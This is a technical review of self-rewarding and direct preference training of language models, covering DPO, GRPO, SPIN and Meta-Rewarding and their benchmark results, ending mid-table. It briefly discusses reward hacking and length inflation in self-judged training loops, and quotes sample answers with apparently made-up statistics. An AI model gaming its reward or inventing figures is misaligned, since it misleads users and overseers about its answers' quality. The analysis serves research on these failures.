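# Self-rewarding and direct preference training of language models: the record on instruction following and on reasoning

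## How a language model is trained on its own judgements

In self-rewarding training, a language model supplies the reward for its own answers. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing at each step the probability of every possible next token. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. After this phase it can continue a passage but often carries out requests badly, so developers train it further, usually on example answers and then on comparisons between better and worse answers. For years people made these comparisons, but in self-rewarding training the model makes them itself.

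Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave two reasons for training a model on its own judgements. The size and quality of the human preference data limit what a model can learn from it, and a separately trained reward model stays frozen while the model it is supposed to guide keeps training. Their model became much better at following instructions but hardly better at mathematics or logic.

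### Preference pairs and the training loop

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers to it, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, the prompt might be "Pens cost £2 for three. What do twelve pens cost?" One answer is £8, because twelve pens make four lots of three. The other is £24, from multiplying twelve by two. The first is marked as chosen and the second as rejected. The pair doesn't show how much better the chosen answer is, or why, and both answers in a pair may be poor.

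Most of the schemes in this field produce their pairs in a loop:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. Something labels the answers, by scoring them or by sorting them into right and wrong.
3. A program picks a better and a worse answer for each prompt and stores them as a pair.
4. A training run on these pairs changes the model.
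5. The changed model goes back to step 1.

Yuan and colleagues drew four answers per prompt. The model gave each answer three scores out of five, which they averaged. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, and they discarded the pair if the two scores were equal. When step 4 uses DPO, the training method explained below, the loop is called iterative DPO. Yuan and colleagues credit the name to Xu and others, who in 2023 ran the same kind of loop with a fixed external reward model. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues changed step 2 so that the model scored its own answers.

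### The DPO loss

Before 2023 the usual way to train a language model on comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers trained a separate reward model on human comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-reward answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can pursue the same goal without the separate reward model.

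Their argument starts from the penalised goal itself, which has a known best solution: the ideal model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, this equation expresses the reward of an answer through the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The derivation then borrows a standard model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels in the subtraction. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but probabilities from two language models:

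$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected answer. For any answer $y$ the log-ratio is

$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer to it; the subscripts w and l stand for winner (the chosen answer) and loser (the rejected one).
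- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$: the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the same answer under the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the model as it stood before this training began.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
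- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer picks.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the training set.

The fraction compares the probability the model now gives an answer with the probability it gave that answer before training. Its logarithm, the log-ratio, is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The margin is β times the difference between the two log-ratios.

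Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as it was before training, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss for this pair is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before the first update, both log-ratios were zero, so the margin was zero and the loss was about 0.69. Training has lowered the loss, but it could still fall much further.

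With β at 1, the same two log-ratios would give a margin of 5 and a loss below 0.01, so further training on the pair would change the model very little. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from the reference before the loss flattens out. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5, and Yuan and colleagues used 0.1.

The update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that grows the more the model misranks the pair. In the example the weight is σ(−0.5), about 0.38. If the labels are swapped, so that the answer at −3 counts as chosen, the loss rises to 0.97 and the weight to 0.62. A mislabelled pair like this therefore gets more weight than a correctly labelled one, because the formula does not distinguish a wrong label from a mistake by the model. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so it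 can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film-review sentiment, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the reinforcement-learning method PPO. None of these tasks requires a chain of reasoning with a checkable result. The paper's open questions include whether a DPO model could label its own answers and so make use of unlabelled prompts.

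### Where the labels come from

DPO works the same way whatever produced the preference label. The schemes differ mostly in where the label comes from, and five sources cover nearly all of them.

| Source of the label | How it separates better from worse | What it needs besides the prompt | Self-generated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | A person reads the answers and picks one | Someone's time, for every pair | No |
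| Separate reward model | A second network gives each answer a score | That network, and usually human comparisons to train it | No |
| The model's own score | The model in training reads each answer along with grading instructions and writes a score | Nothing | Yes |
| Majority vote | Answers that reach the most common final result beat the others | Nothing, but the results must be easy to compare | Yes |
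| Answer key | A program compares the final result with the known correct one | A correct result for every problem | No |

The last column of the table depends on whether the model could produce the label from an unlabelled prompt alone. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a process as self-improvement if it runs without continuing human annotation, even if it uses teacher models, verifiers or reward models. That definition suits a survey of automation, but it is too wide for finding out whether a model's own judgement is good enough to learn from, because an outside verifier adds correct information that the model may not have had. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) separates self-reward from model-based and rule-based rewards, which is closer to the division in the table. The strictest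 set-up is a closed loop, in which the model gets only unlabelled prompts and must generate every label itself.

Self-generated labels can still depend on human work. Before the model began training on its own judgements, Yuan and colleagues trained it on human-written answers and on sample gradings, keeping only those whose scores agreed with human rankings.

A language model prompted to score or compare answers is called a model judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge". Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) first studied this practice systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In the three forms they described, the judge compares two answers, grades a single answer, or grades with a reference solution provided. On open-ended questions, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

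The same study found faults in the models' judgements. Shown two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 24%. When the researchers lengthened answers containing lists by adding a reworded copy of each list, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the longer version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. The researchers could not determine whether judges favour their own writing, because the differences were small and they had little data.

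GPT-4 did worst at grading mathematics. On ten questions, each graded with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings. Asking it to reason step by step cut that to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. The sample is tiny and the models are from 2023, but GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, and the answers it was grading misled it. Self-rewarding depends on a generation–verification gap, meaning that a model recognises correct answers better than it produces them. On these easy arithmetic questions, GPT-4 was better at producing correct answers than at recognising them.

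A majority vote selects an answer without grading. The idea comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), where it improved answers without any training. The method samples several worked solutions to one problem and keeps the most frequent final result. This beat a single chain of reasoning on all four language models in the study. It works as long as the correct solutions agree on one result and the wrong ones are spread over many. If the model tends to make the same mistake every time, the vote selects the wrong result. The method also has no obvious use for a travel blog post, because the samples have no shared final result to count.

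### GRPO

Some of the later schemes replace DPO with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, receives a number for it, and an algorithm makes that answer more or less likely accordingly. The number means little without a point of comparison, since a reward of 0.6 may be good for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard algorithm, trains an additional network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate what reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. GRPO draws a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the yardstick. The advantage of answer $i$, which decides how far its probability moves, is

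$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. That happens, as *RePO* (2025) points out, mainly with prompts that are far too easy or far too hard, or when the model's answers have become too alike. As in RLHF, a penalty holds the model near a reference model.

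*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and took the rewards from a trained reward model. Its 7-billion-parameter model went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. GRPO can use any reward, including a majority vote or the model's own score. It uses every answer in the group, while DPO uses only two. GRPO also trains online, sampling new answers as the model changes, whereas basic DPO trains offline on answers fixed before training starts. Iterative DPO is in between, with new answers once per round.

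### What the benchmarks measure

The claim that a scheme helps "chat" but not "reasoning" rests on two kinds of test. The chat tests, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, use a model to judge the responses, while the reasoning tests, GSM8K, MATH and ARC, compare each answer with a known one.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions of the kind users type into a chatbot. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the win rate depends heavily on the length of the answers. The baseline scores 50.0% against itself by definition, but the same model scored 64.3% when told to answer in as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told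 to be concise.

The correction for length uses a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how the two answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction when the length difference is set to zero. On this measure, the wordy version of the baseline scored 51.6% and the concise version 41.9%. Across models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

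The length-controlled measure only partly corrects for length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the same model scored between 23% and 29% on this measure, depending only on the length it was told to aim for. A gain of two or three points in a self-rewarding experiment could therefore come from a change in length alone, and a judge that scores long answers higher would tend to produce such a change.

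Arena-Hard works in a similar way with harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered 200,000 user prompts down to 500 that ask for something specific and difficult, many of them technical. A judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4, in both orders, on a five-point scale. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include mathematics and reasoning. In the self-rewarding papers, GPT-4 usually grades the answers out of ten. Li and colleagues found that the confidence intervals of two models did not overlap for 87% of pairs on Arena-Hard, 83% on AlpacaEval 2 with length control and 23% on MT-Bench, so small changes in MT-Bench scores are weak evidence of a real difference.

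*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. About 1,000 of them are for testing. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 problems from school competitions at five levels of difficulty, 5,000 of them for testing. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the correct one, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same.

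*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of 7,787 multiple-choice school science questions. Researchers mostly report results on its Challenge part, which contains the questions that two simple word-matching algorithms both got wrong. ARC is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.

These checks test only the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues warned that some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and the risk is surely greater on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick a letter. GSM8K and MATH are also old, and testing the strongest models requires harder problems, such as the Olympiad problems in *MathNet* (2026), on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4%. GSM8K and MATH are still adequate for comparing a small open model before and after a round of training.

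Accuracy on these sets is normally measured with one answer per problem, but two other measures use several. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of problems on which the most common result among the samples is correct. Pass@k, which Cobbe and colleagues called test@N, is the share on which at least one of k samples is correct. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, three times with the correct 12 and five times with 15. The problem counts as solved under pass@8 but not under majority vote, and a sample picked at random from the eight has a three-in-eight chance of being correct. Pass@k is therefore the accuracy a perfect judge could reach by choosing among the model's own samples. Computing it requires an answer key, which a model in a closed loop does not have.

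## Self-Rewarding Language Models: large gains in chat, little in mathematics

Self-rewarding training got its name from an experiment that Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University published in January 2024. They started from Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had pretrained but not tuned for conversation, and trained three models in sequence, called M1, M2 and M3. M1 had only ordinary supervised training, M2 had one round of self-rewarding after that, and M3 had two. Any effect of self-rewarding must therefore appear between M1 and M3, not between an earlier model and M1.

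### The seed data and the two rounds

The researchers trained M1 on two sets of examples. The first has 3,200 prompts with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people also ranked the answers. The researchers used only the opening turns of English conversations and the top-ranked answers. The second set has 1,630 examples of grading. Open Assistant has rankings but no written gradings, so the researchers generated them with a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on the 3,200 answers alone, which was also their supervised baseline in later comparisons. This model wrote a short justification and a score out of five for each answer, and the researchers kept the gradings that agreed with the human ranking. Too many of the scores were 4, so they removed some of those.

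In the first round of self-rewarding, M1 wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. Averaging the scores evened out the variation between them and made ties rarer, since an average can fall between whole points. The round produced 3,964 preference pairs, and training M1 on them with DPO produced M2. M2 then generated 6,942 pairs in the same way, which were used to train M3.

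The training loop used two outside models. Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's conversational version of the model, wrote the new prompts and stayed fixed throughout. That probably matters little, because when the researchers asked M1, M2 and M3 to write prompts themselves, all three managed it in 30 cases out of 30, although M2 and M3 tended to go on and answer them. The use of Anthropic's Claude 2 in choosing when to stop training matters more. Every 200 steps the researchers saved a copy of the model, and Claude 2 compared the new copy's answers with those of the previous copy on 253 prompts. Claude 2 labelled none of the training pairs, but its preferences helped decide which copy became the final model.

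Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop without the 1,630 grading examples. The model then often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give were usually 4. With so many ties, the same number of prompts yielded only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The resulting models still beat the supervised baseline, but by much less.

In another variant, the researchers dropped the rejected answers and added 11,254 answers that the model had given full marks to the supervised training data. In a direct comparison with the baseline, the new model won 29% of the time and lost 30%. Training on its own top-rated answers didn't help the model, so the benefit of the loop seems to come from the contrast between better and worse answers.

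### The scoring rubric

The judge reads the prompt and one answer, then awards up to five points, which add up:

1. The answer is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete or partly off the subject.
2. It deals with a substantial part of the question, though it may not resolve it.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way, whether or not it reads like the work of an AI assistant.
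4. It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and it is direct, comprehensive, well organised and helpful.
5. It fits the question perfectly, has nothing superfluous, reflects expert knowledge and is engaging and insightful.

The judge first writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total score. The instructions also mention knowledge from web search, though the model could not search the web.

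None of the five points explicitly depends on the answer being correct, and the instructions do not tell the judge to solve the problem or check any steps. In the earlier twelve-pens example, the wrong answer of £24 is relevant, covers the whole question and could easily be well organised, so a judge that followed the wording literally could give it four points. The judge could mark the answer down under the words "useful" and "expert knowledge", but only if it noticed the mistake. Even GPT-4, a much stronger model than Llama 2, accepted most of the wrong answers in the small mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues.

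For chat, the additive rubric worked far better than the prompt the researchers tried first, which asked the judge to choose between five grades of quality. The supervised baseline, acting as judge, ranked 65.1% of answer pairs in the same order as people had when it used the additive rubric, but only 26.6% when it used the multiple-choice version. Scores from the multiple-choice version also correlated slightly negatively with the human rankings. Yuan and colleagues think the additive rubric helps because it breaks the judgement into smaller ones. The model, the answers and the five-point range were the same in both cases, so the quality of a self-assigned reward can depend heavily on the wording of the grading instructions.

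### Results in chat

| Measure | Supervised baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Answer pairs ranked as people ranked them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: the other five categories | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
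| GSM8K | 50.72% | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.97% | 57.51% | 54.51% | 53.13% |

The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 doubled in two rounds. On the leaderboard at the time, M3 ranked above Claude 2 (17.19%), Gemini Pro (16.85%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%). It also ranked above Llama 2-Chat 70B (13.87%), which Meta trained from the same base model with more than a million human annotations.

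The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the models directly on 256 other prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if its verdict changed. M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of the prompts and lost on 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. M1 and the supervised baseline were almost evenly matched, so learning to grade had not made M1 better or worse at following instructions.

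For the human evaluation, three people judged each comparison on 50 of these prompts without knowing which model wrote which answer. Against the supervised baseline, M1 won 28% of comparisons and lost 46%, M2 won 56% and lost 20%, and M3 won 66% and lost 18%. The judges were the paper's own authors and the sample is small, but the change from M1 to M3 is too large to attribute to chance.

M3 was also a slightly better judge than M1. It agreed with human rankings on 81.7% of held-out pairs of Open Assistant answers, up from 78.7%, without any new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is itself a form of instruction following, so a model that improves at one also improves at the other. They describe a virtuous circle in which each model makes better training data for the next, though they expect the gains to level off in practice.

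The evidence for such a circle is weak. Most of the improvement in judging came from the human-filtered grading examples, which had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. On another measure, the share of full-mark answers that people had also ranked first, M3 did worse than M2 (43.2% against 44.3%). The test also uses ordinary chat answers, so it doesn't measure whether the model can recognise a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) later studied the reliability of such judges in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, and found that different ways of getting a preference out of the same model often give conflicting results.

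### The growth in answer length

The average length of answers on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 to 2,552, presumably in characters, since the paper gives no unit. The win rates in the table are not corrected for length, because the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval came out only in April 2024. M3's lead over M1 is 10.5 points, far less than the swing Dubois and colleagues produced just by asking one model for more or less detail, so length could account for a large part of the lead.

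Length probably doesn't account for all of the rise in win rate. Answers grew by 460 between M1 and M2 and by 1,000 between M2 and M3, but the win rate rose by similar amounts, 5.4 and 5.1 points. If length alone explained the gains, one would expect a bigger rise in the second round, unless judges care less about extra length as answers get longer.

The human evaluation can't settle the matter either. Dubois and colleagues report that AlpacaEval's developers at first didn't control for length because people had shown similar biases. Longer answers may also deserve some of their advantage. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues split the win rate into a part that reflects qualities such as correctness and a part that reflects how much information the answer contains, and found that length affects the win rate through the second part. Users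 who ask open questions about travel or cooking often want more information.

The rubric would tend to produce longer answers even if the judge had no general bias towards them. Its second point rewards covering more of the question and its fourth rewards being comprehensive, while only the fifth penalises superfluous material. If the judge leans even slightly towards longer answers, the chosen answer will on average be longer than the rejected one, and DPO will make the next model more long-winded. That model then writes the candidates for the next round. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the gain, and leave open whether their loop allows reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated.

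### Results in mathematics and reasoning

GSM8K scores only the final number, so a longer answer does not in itself raise the score. M1 solved 60.27% of the problems, M2 59.29% and M3 57.70%. A drop of 2.6 points on a test of this size could be chance, so it is weak evidence that self-rewarding does harm. But the two rounds that doubled the win rate in chat clearly brought no comparable gain in arithmetic.

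Compared with the supervised baseline instead, M3 gains seven points, but none of that gain comes from self-rewarding. The baseline scored 50.72% and M1 60.27%, and they differ only in that M1 also trained on the 1,630 grading examples. It isn't clear why learning to grade chat answers should help with word problems. It may help because the grading examples have the model write out its reasons before giving a score, which is also how one solves a word problem. Part of the effect may also have been to prevent a loss, since Llama 2 scored 56.80% before any fine-tuning and training on the chat answers alone had lowered its score by six points.

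The MT-Bench results are more favourable. The average score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10, and the average for the other five categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. The technical categories improved more as a percentage of their starting score, but they also had far more room to improve. They closed about a twentieth of the gap to a perfect 10, while the other categories closed more than a third.

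The separate scores weaken the case further. From M1 to M3, mathematics rose from 3.05 to 3.50, coding from 4.10 to 4.20 and reasoning from 4.35 to 4.80. M3 still scored below the supervised baseline on reasoning, which had reached 5.30 without ever training on its own judgements. Each score averages only twenty answers, so a rise of 0.45 is nine extra points across all twenty. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) found that MT-Bench agrees with the human votes on Chatbot Arena only about a quarter of the time after accounting for uncertainty in the scores.

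Scores fell between M1 and M3 on seven of the nine standard benchmarks that Yuan and colleagues ran. ARC-Challenge dropped by 4.4 points, ARC-Easy by 5.8 and Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, by 3.6. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, didn't change. The researchers describe the results as roughly stable and point to the "alignment tax", the small losses on standard tests that OpenAI had seen when it tuned models on human feedback. They also warn that five of the nine tests, including ARC-Challenge, score the model on which of the given options it assigns the highest probability, rather than on an answer it writes. That has little to do with what DPO was training. This is a fair defence for ARC but doesn't apply to GSM8K, where the model has to write the answer itself.

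When GPT-4 sorted AlpacaEval's 805 instructions into twenty categories, 52 instructions fell under mathematics and logical reasoning. The researchers report that their method brought no improvement in this category, although the win rate rose in most of the others. Because these instructions make up only 6.5% of the test, the overall win rate can double without any progress on them.

### Why reasoning lagged behind

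Yuan and colleagues give two explanations for the small gains in mathematics. First, the new prompts imitate the seed prompts from Open Assistant, which contain few reasoning tasks, so the model got little practice at them. They propose using a wider range of seed prompts. Second, their training mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has.

The shortage of mathematics prompts is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the small gains in mathematics. More prompts would give the model more practice, but the same judge would still label the answers with the same rubric. If the judge can't tell a correct solution from a well-presented wrong one, extra prompts mostly add mislabelled pairs. The experiment can't separate the effect of too few reasoning prompts from that of a poor judge of reasoning, because both were present in every round. Researchers later ran the same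 loop with an answer key in place of the judge, which at least removes the judge as a possible cause.

The explanation from existing knowledge has a different weakness, which is that the model probably had unused ability in mathematics as well as in chat. M1 solved about 60% of GSM8K problems with one attempt each and would almost certainly have solved more with four. A training method that made better use of what the model could already do should have made some of those occasional successes regular, which would have raised the GSM8K score. The loop drew out only the ability in chat; to do the same in mathematics, the judge would have had to pick the correct solutions from among the four candidates, and the researchers never measured how often it did so.

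*Self-Rewarding Language Models* tested only one base model, with one set of seed prompts and one sequence of training rounds, and calls its results preliminary. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) nevertheless cites the experiment as evidence that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and proposes judging individual steps of a solution instead of the whole.

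### SPIN: the model's own answers as the rejected ones

Another method from January 2024, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), trains a model on its own answers without a judge. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts from an ordinary supervised data set, which pairs each prompt with a good answer. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, and training treats the data set's answer as chosen and the model's as rejected, whatever their actual quality. The loss has the same form as in DPO, with the model from the previous round as the reference. The procedure then repeats with fresh answers from the new model, so each model learns to tell the data set's answers from those of its predecessor.

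Chen and colleagues worked out where this process leads. If training in each round finds the best possible solution, the next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the model after round $t$, $\pi_{\text{data}}$ gives the probability of each answer in the data set, and $\lambda$ has the same role as β in DPO. The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The update raises the probability of answers that are more common in the data than in the model's output and lowers the probability of those the model overuses. With λ at 1, the next model matches the data exactly, and a larger λ means a smaller step. The experiment mostly used 0.1. The exact solution would then overshoot the data, but an actual training run stops long before reaching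 that solution.

Once the model's answers have the same distribution as those in the data set, any given answer is as likely to be the rejected one as the chosen one. Raising its probability lowers the loss on some pairs and raises it equally on others, so the model has nothing left to learn. The loss doesn't measure correctness, so SPIN can improve a model's mathematics only to the extent that the answers in the data set are better than the model's own, or contain reasoning that carries over to mathematics.

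Chen and colleagues started with Zephyr-7B-SFT, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B that had received supervised training on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. They took 50,000 prompts from the same set and ran four rounds. From the second round on, they added the previous round's pairs to the new ones, for 100,000 in total. OpenAI's Turbo models generated the UltraChat dialogues, so the model in effect learned to prefer a commercial system's answers to its own, although Chen and colleagues describe the chosen answers as human.

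Its reasoning scores rose, unlike those of the self-rewarding model:

| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.76% | 60.41% |
| One more pass of supervised training | 25.85% | 57.76% |
| DPO on about 62,000 pairs rated by GPT-4 | 33.43% | 63.65% |
| SPIN, first round | 35.10% | 63.40% |
| SPIN, second round | 35.78% | 65.19% |
| SPIN, third round | 38.06% | 65.96% |
| SPIN, fourth round | 38.97% | 65.87% |

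Another pass of supervised training on UltraChat lowered both scores, so the good answers alone don't explain the gain. The model also needed its own answers for comparison. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that training on full-mark answers without rejected ones didn't help. On GSM8K, one round of SPIN also beat DPO with GPT-4's ratings, and further DPO training after the fourth round lowered the score slightly, to 37.98%.

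It is less certain that the model became better at reasoning. Two thirds of the GSM8K gain came in the first round, and the starting model had already had chat training, which had lowered Llama 2's score on the same test by six points. Part of SPIN's gain may therefore come from recovering an ability that Mistral 7B had before chat training. The effect on logic was tiny. On a set of formal fallacies, where the model decides whether an argument is valid and a guess is right half the time, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 51.2% after three rounds. Accuracy on questions about causes rose from 56.15% to 59.36%.

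The paper's sample answers suggest that the model learned style more readily than accuracy. When asked how commuters in Southampton travel, the starting model gave precise percentages that were apparently made up, while the reference answer opened with a disclaimer about having no current data. After one round of training, the model's answer included the same disclaimer and left out the percentages. The third-round model's answer to a question about economic growth in the town of Horsham also opened with a disclaimer about lacking recent data, but then quoted growth forecasts to a tenth of a percent from a supposed report by the accounting firm PwC.

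SPIN can't make a model better than the answers it imitates, which Chen and colleagues name as the method's main limitation. It also needs a reference answer for every prompt. The self-rewarding loop has neither restriction, since the model can grade answers to any prompt, but how much the model can improve depends on how well it judges.

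## Meta-Rewarding and other attempts to keep the judge reliable

Yuan and colleagues did not train their model further in grading once the loop had begun. If the model keeps getting better at writing answers but not at judging them, its scores will eventually stop separating good answers from better ones. In July 2024, Wu, Yuan and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* by also training the judge inside the loop.

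### How the model learns to judge

In Meta-Rewarding, one model does three jobs. As the actor it writes answers, as the judge it scores them, and as the meta-judge it compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the better one. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already tuned for conversation, and first trained it on the grading examples from the original experiment. They then ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each:

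1. The actor writes seven answers to each prompt.
2. The judge scores every answer eleven times with the original five-point rubric, and the average becomes the answer's reward.
3. A program picks a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt, using a rule that favours shorter answers.
4. For each prompt, the program also finds the answer whose eleven scores vary the most, because the judge is least certain about it.
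5. The meta-judge sees that answer, the rubric and two of the eleven judgements, and explains which one applies the rubric more accurately. It does this for every pair of judgements, in both orders.
6. The program turns the wins into Elo scores. The judgement with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the judgement with the lowest becomes the rejected one.
7. DPO trains the model on the pairs of answers and the pairs of judgements together.

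Elo scores are best known from chess, where they summarise many games between different players in one number per player. Here the players are the eleven judgements, which make 55 pairs. The program looks for the scores $\varepsilon$ that best explain the results, by maximising

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log \sigma(\varepsilon_m-\varepsilon_n)$$

where $B_{mn}$ is the weighted number of times judgement $m$ beat judgement $n$. This is the Bradley–Terry model again. The weights correct for a preference for one position. If the judgement shown first wins 60% of all comparisons, a win in first place counts 0.4 and a win in second place 0.6.

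The meta-judge also tended to prefer longer judgements, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the chosen judgement exceeded a limit of 1,000 or 1,100 characters. They trained the judge only in the first two rounds and used only pairs of answers in rounds three and four.

### Choosing the shortest of the best answers

In the original experiment, answers more than doubled in length over two rounds. Wu and colleagues dealt with this when they picked the pairs. Their program chooses the shortest of the answers scoring near the top, rather than always the highest-scoring one, and rejects the longest of those near the bottom.

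A parameter between 0 and 1 sets the width of these two groups as a fraction of the distance between the best and worst scores. If the best answer to a prompt scored 4.6, the worst scored 3.6, and the parameter is 0.4, answers scoring 4.2 or higher are in the top group, and those scoring 4.0 or lower are in the bottom group. A short answer that scored 4.3 would then be chosen over a long one that scored 4.6. If the parameter is 0, the rule has no effect.

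The rule limited the growth in response length. Average length on AlpacaEval rose from 1,899 characters to 2,003 over four rounds, but reached 2,212 when the rule was switched off in the last round. In a comparison run without the meta-judge, raising the parameter from 0 to 0.3 in the last round lowered the ordinary win rate from 36.1% to 32.0% and raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.7% to 35.8%. Part of the ordinary win rate had therefore come from longer responses.

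### Results with and without the meta-judge

The comparison run used the same model, prompts and type of length control, but trained only on pairs of answers. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are length-controlled win rates.

| | AlpacaEval 2, with meta-judge | AlpacaEval 2, without | Arena-Hard, with meta-judge | Arena-Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92% | 22.92% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
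| After the grading examples | 25.47% | 25.47% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Round 1 | 27.85% | 26.93% | 25.1% | 23.2% |
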